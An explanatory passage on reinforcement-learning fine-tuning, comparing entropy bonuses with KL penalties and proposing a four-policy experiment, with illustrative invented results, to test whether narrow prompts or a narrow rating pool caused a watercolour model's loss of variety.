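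Adding an entropy bonus to the reward in the single-example experiment raised the MATH500 score from 70.8% to 74.8%, while a bonus three times as large gave 73.6%. Cobbe and colleagues found that a larger entropy bonus, or replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones, improved success on new levels more than any standard method they tried for reducing overfitting.

With an entropy bonus of weight α and no KL penalty, the optimal policy is

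π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α)

With an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, the base model no longer affects the optimal policy. Two outputs with the same reward become equally likely, even if one is a story and the other is nonsense that scores too highly. A KL penalty keeps the base model's odds between them, which is safer for stories. Varied prompts alone don't prevent the loss of variety, since a policy can write the same kind of story about a hundred different subjects.

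### An experiment to separate the causes

The watercolour runs can't show whether the pool or the prompt made the model narrow, because both covered only the hibiscus. A developer could find out by training four policies:

| | Hibiscus prompts only | Prompts for 20 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rated hibiscuses | Policy A | Policy B |
| 200 rated paintings, 10 of each subject | Policy C | Policy D |

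Both pools contain the same number of paintings, so only their variety differs. The hibiscus prompts should come in 20 wordings to match the number of prompts, and all runs should use the same number of rollouts and steps. The ratings must also affect the reward. In the original project, swapping the "love" and "okay" labels would have changed nothing, so a better choice is a reward model trained to prefer loved paintings to okay ones of the same subject.

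Each policy then paints 20 subjects that appear in neither the pools nor the prompts. Some should be close to the training subjects, such as another flower, and others far from them, such as a bridge. Raters, who should include the person who rated the pools, compare each painting with one by the base model without knowing which model produced which.

Suppose the policies beat the base model in 52% (A, narrow prompts and narrow pool), 68% (B, varied prompts and narrow pool), 54% (C, narrow prompts and varied pool) and 75% (D, varied prompts and varied pool) of comparisons. Varied prompts then add 16 points with the narrow pool and 21 with the varied one, or 18.5 on average. A varied pool adds 2 points with narrow prompts and 7 with varied ones, or 4.5 on average. In this invented result, the narrow prompts were the main cause of the narrowness, and the varied pool helped mostly when the policy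 had varied subjects to paint. If instead only D improved, the developer would need to vary both the prompts and the pool.

With 20 paintings per subject, each policy gets 400 comparisons, and chance alone would typically move its win rate by 2.5 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because paintings of the same subject resemble one another and two training runs with identical settings can give different results. Training each policy three times, for twelve runs in all, would be a sensible minimum.

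The developer should also calculate the reward for every test painting. If policy B's horses get high rewards but the raters dislike them, the reward learned from the hibiscus pool has not generalised well enough to horses. If policy C's horses get low rewards and the raters also dislike them, the reward has generalised to horses but the policy hasn't.
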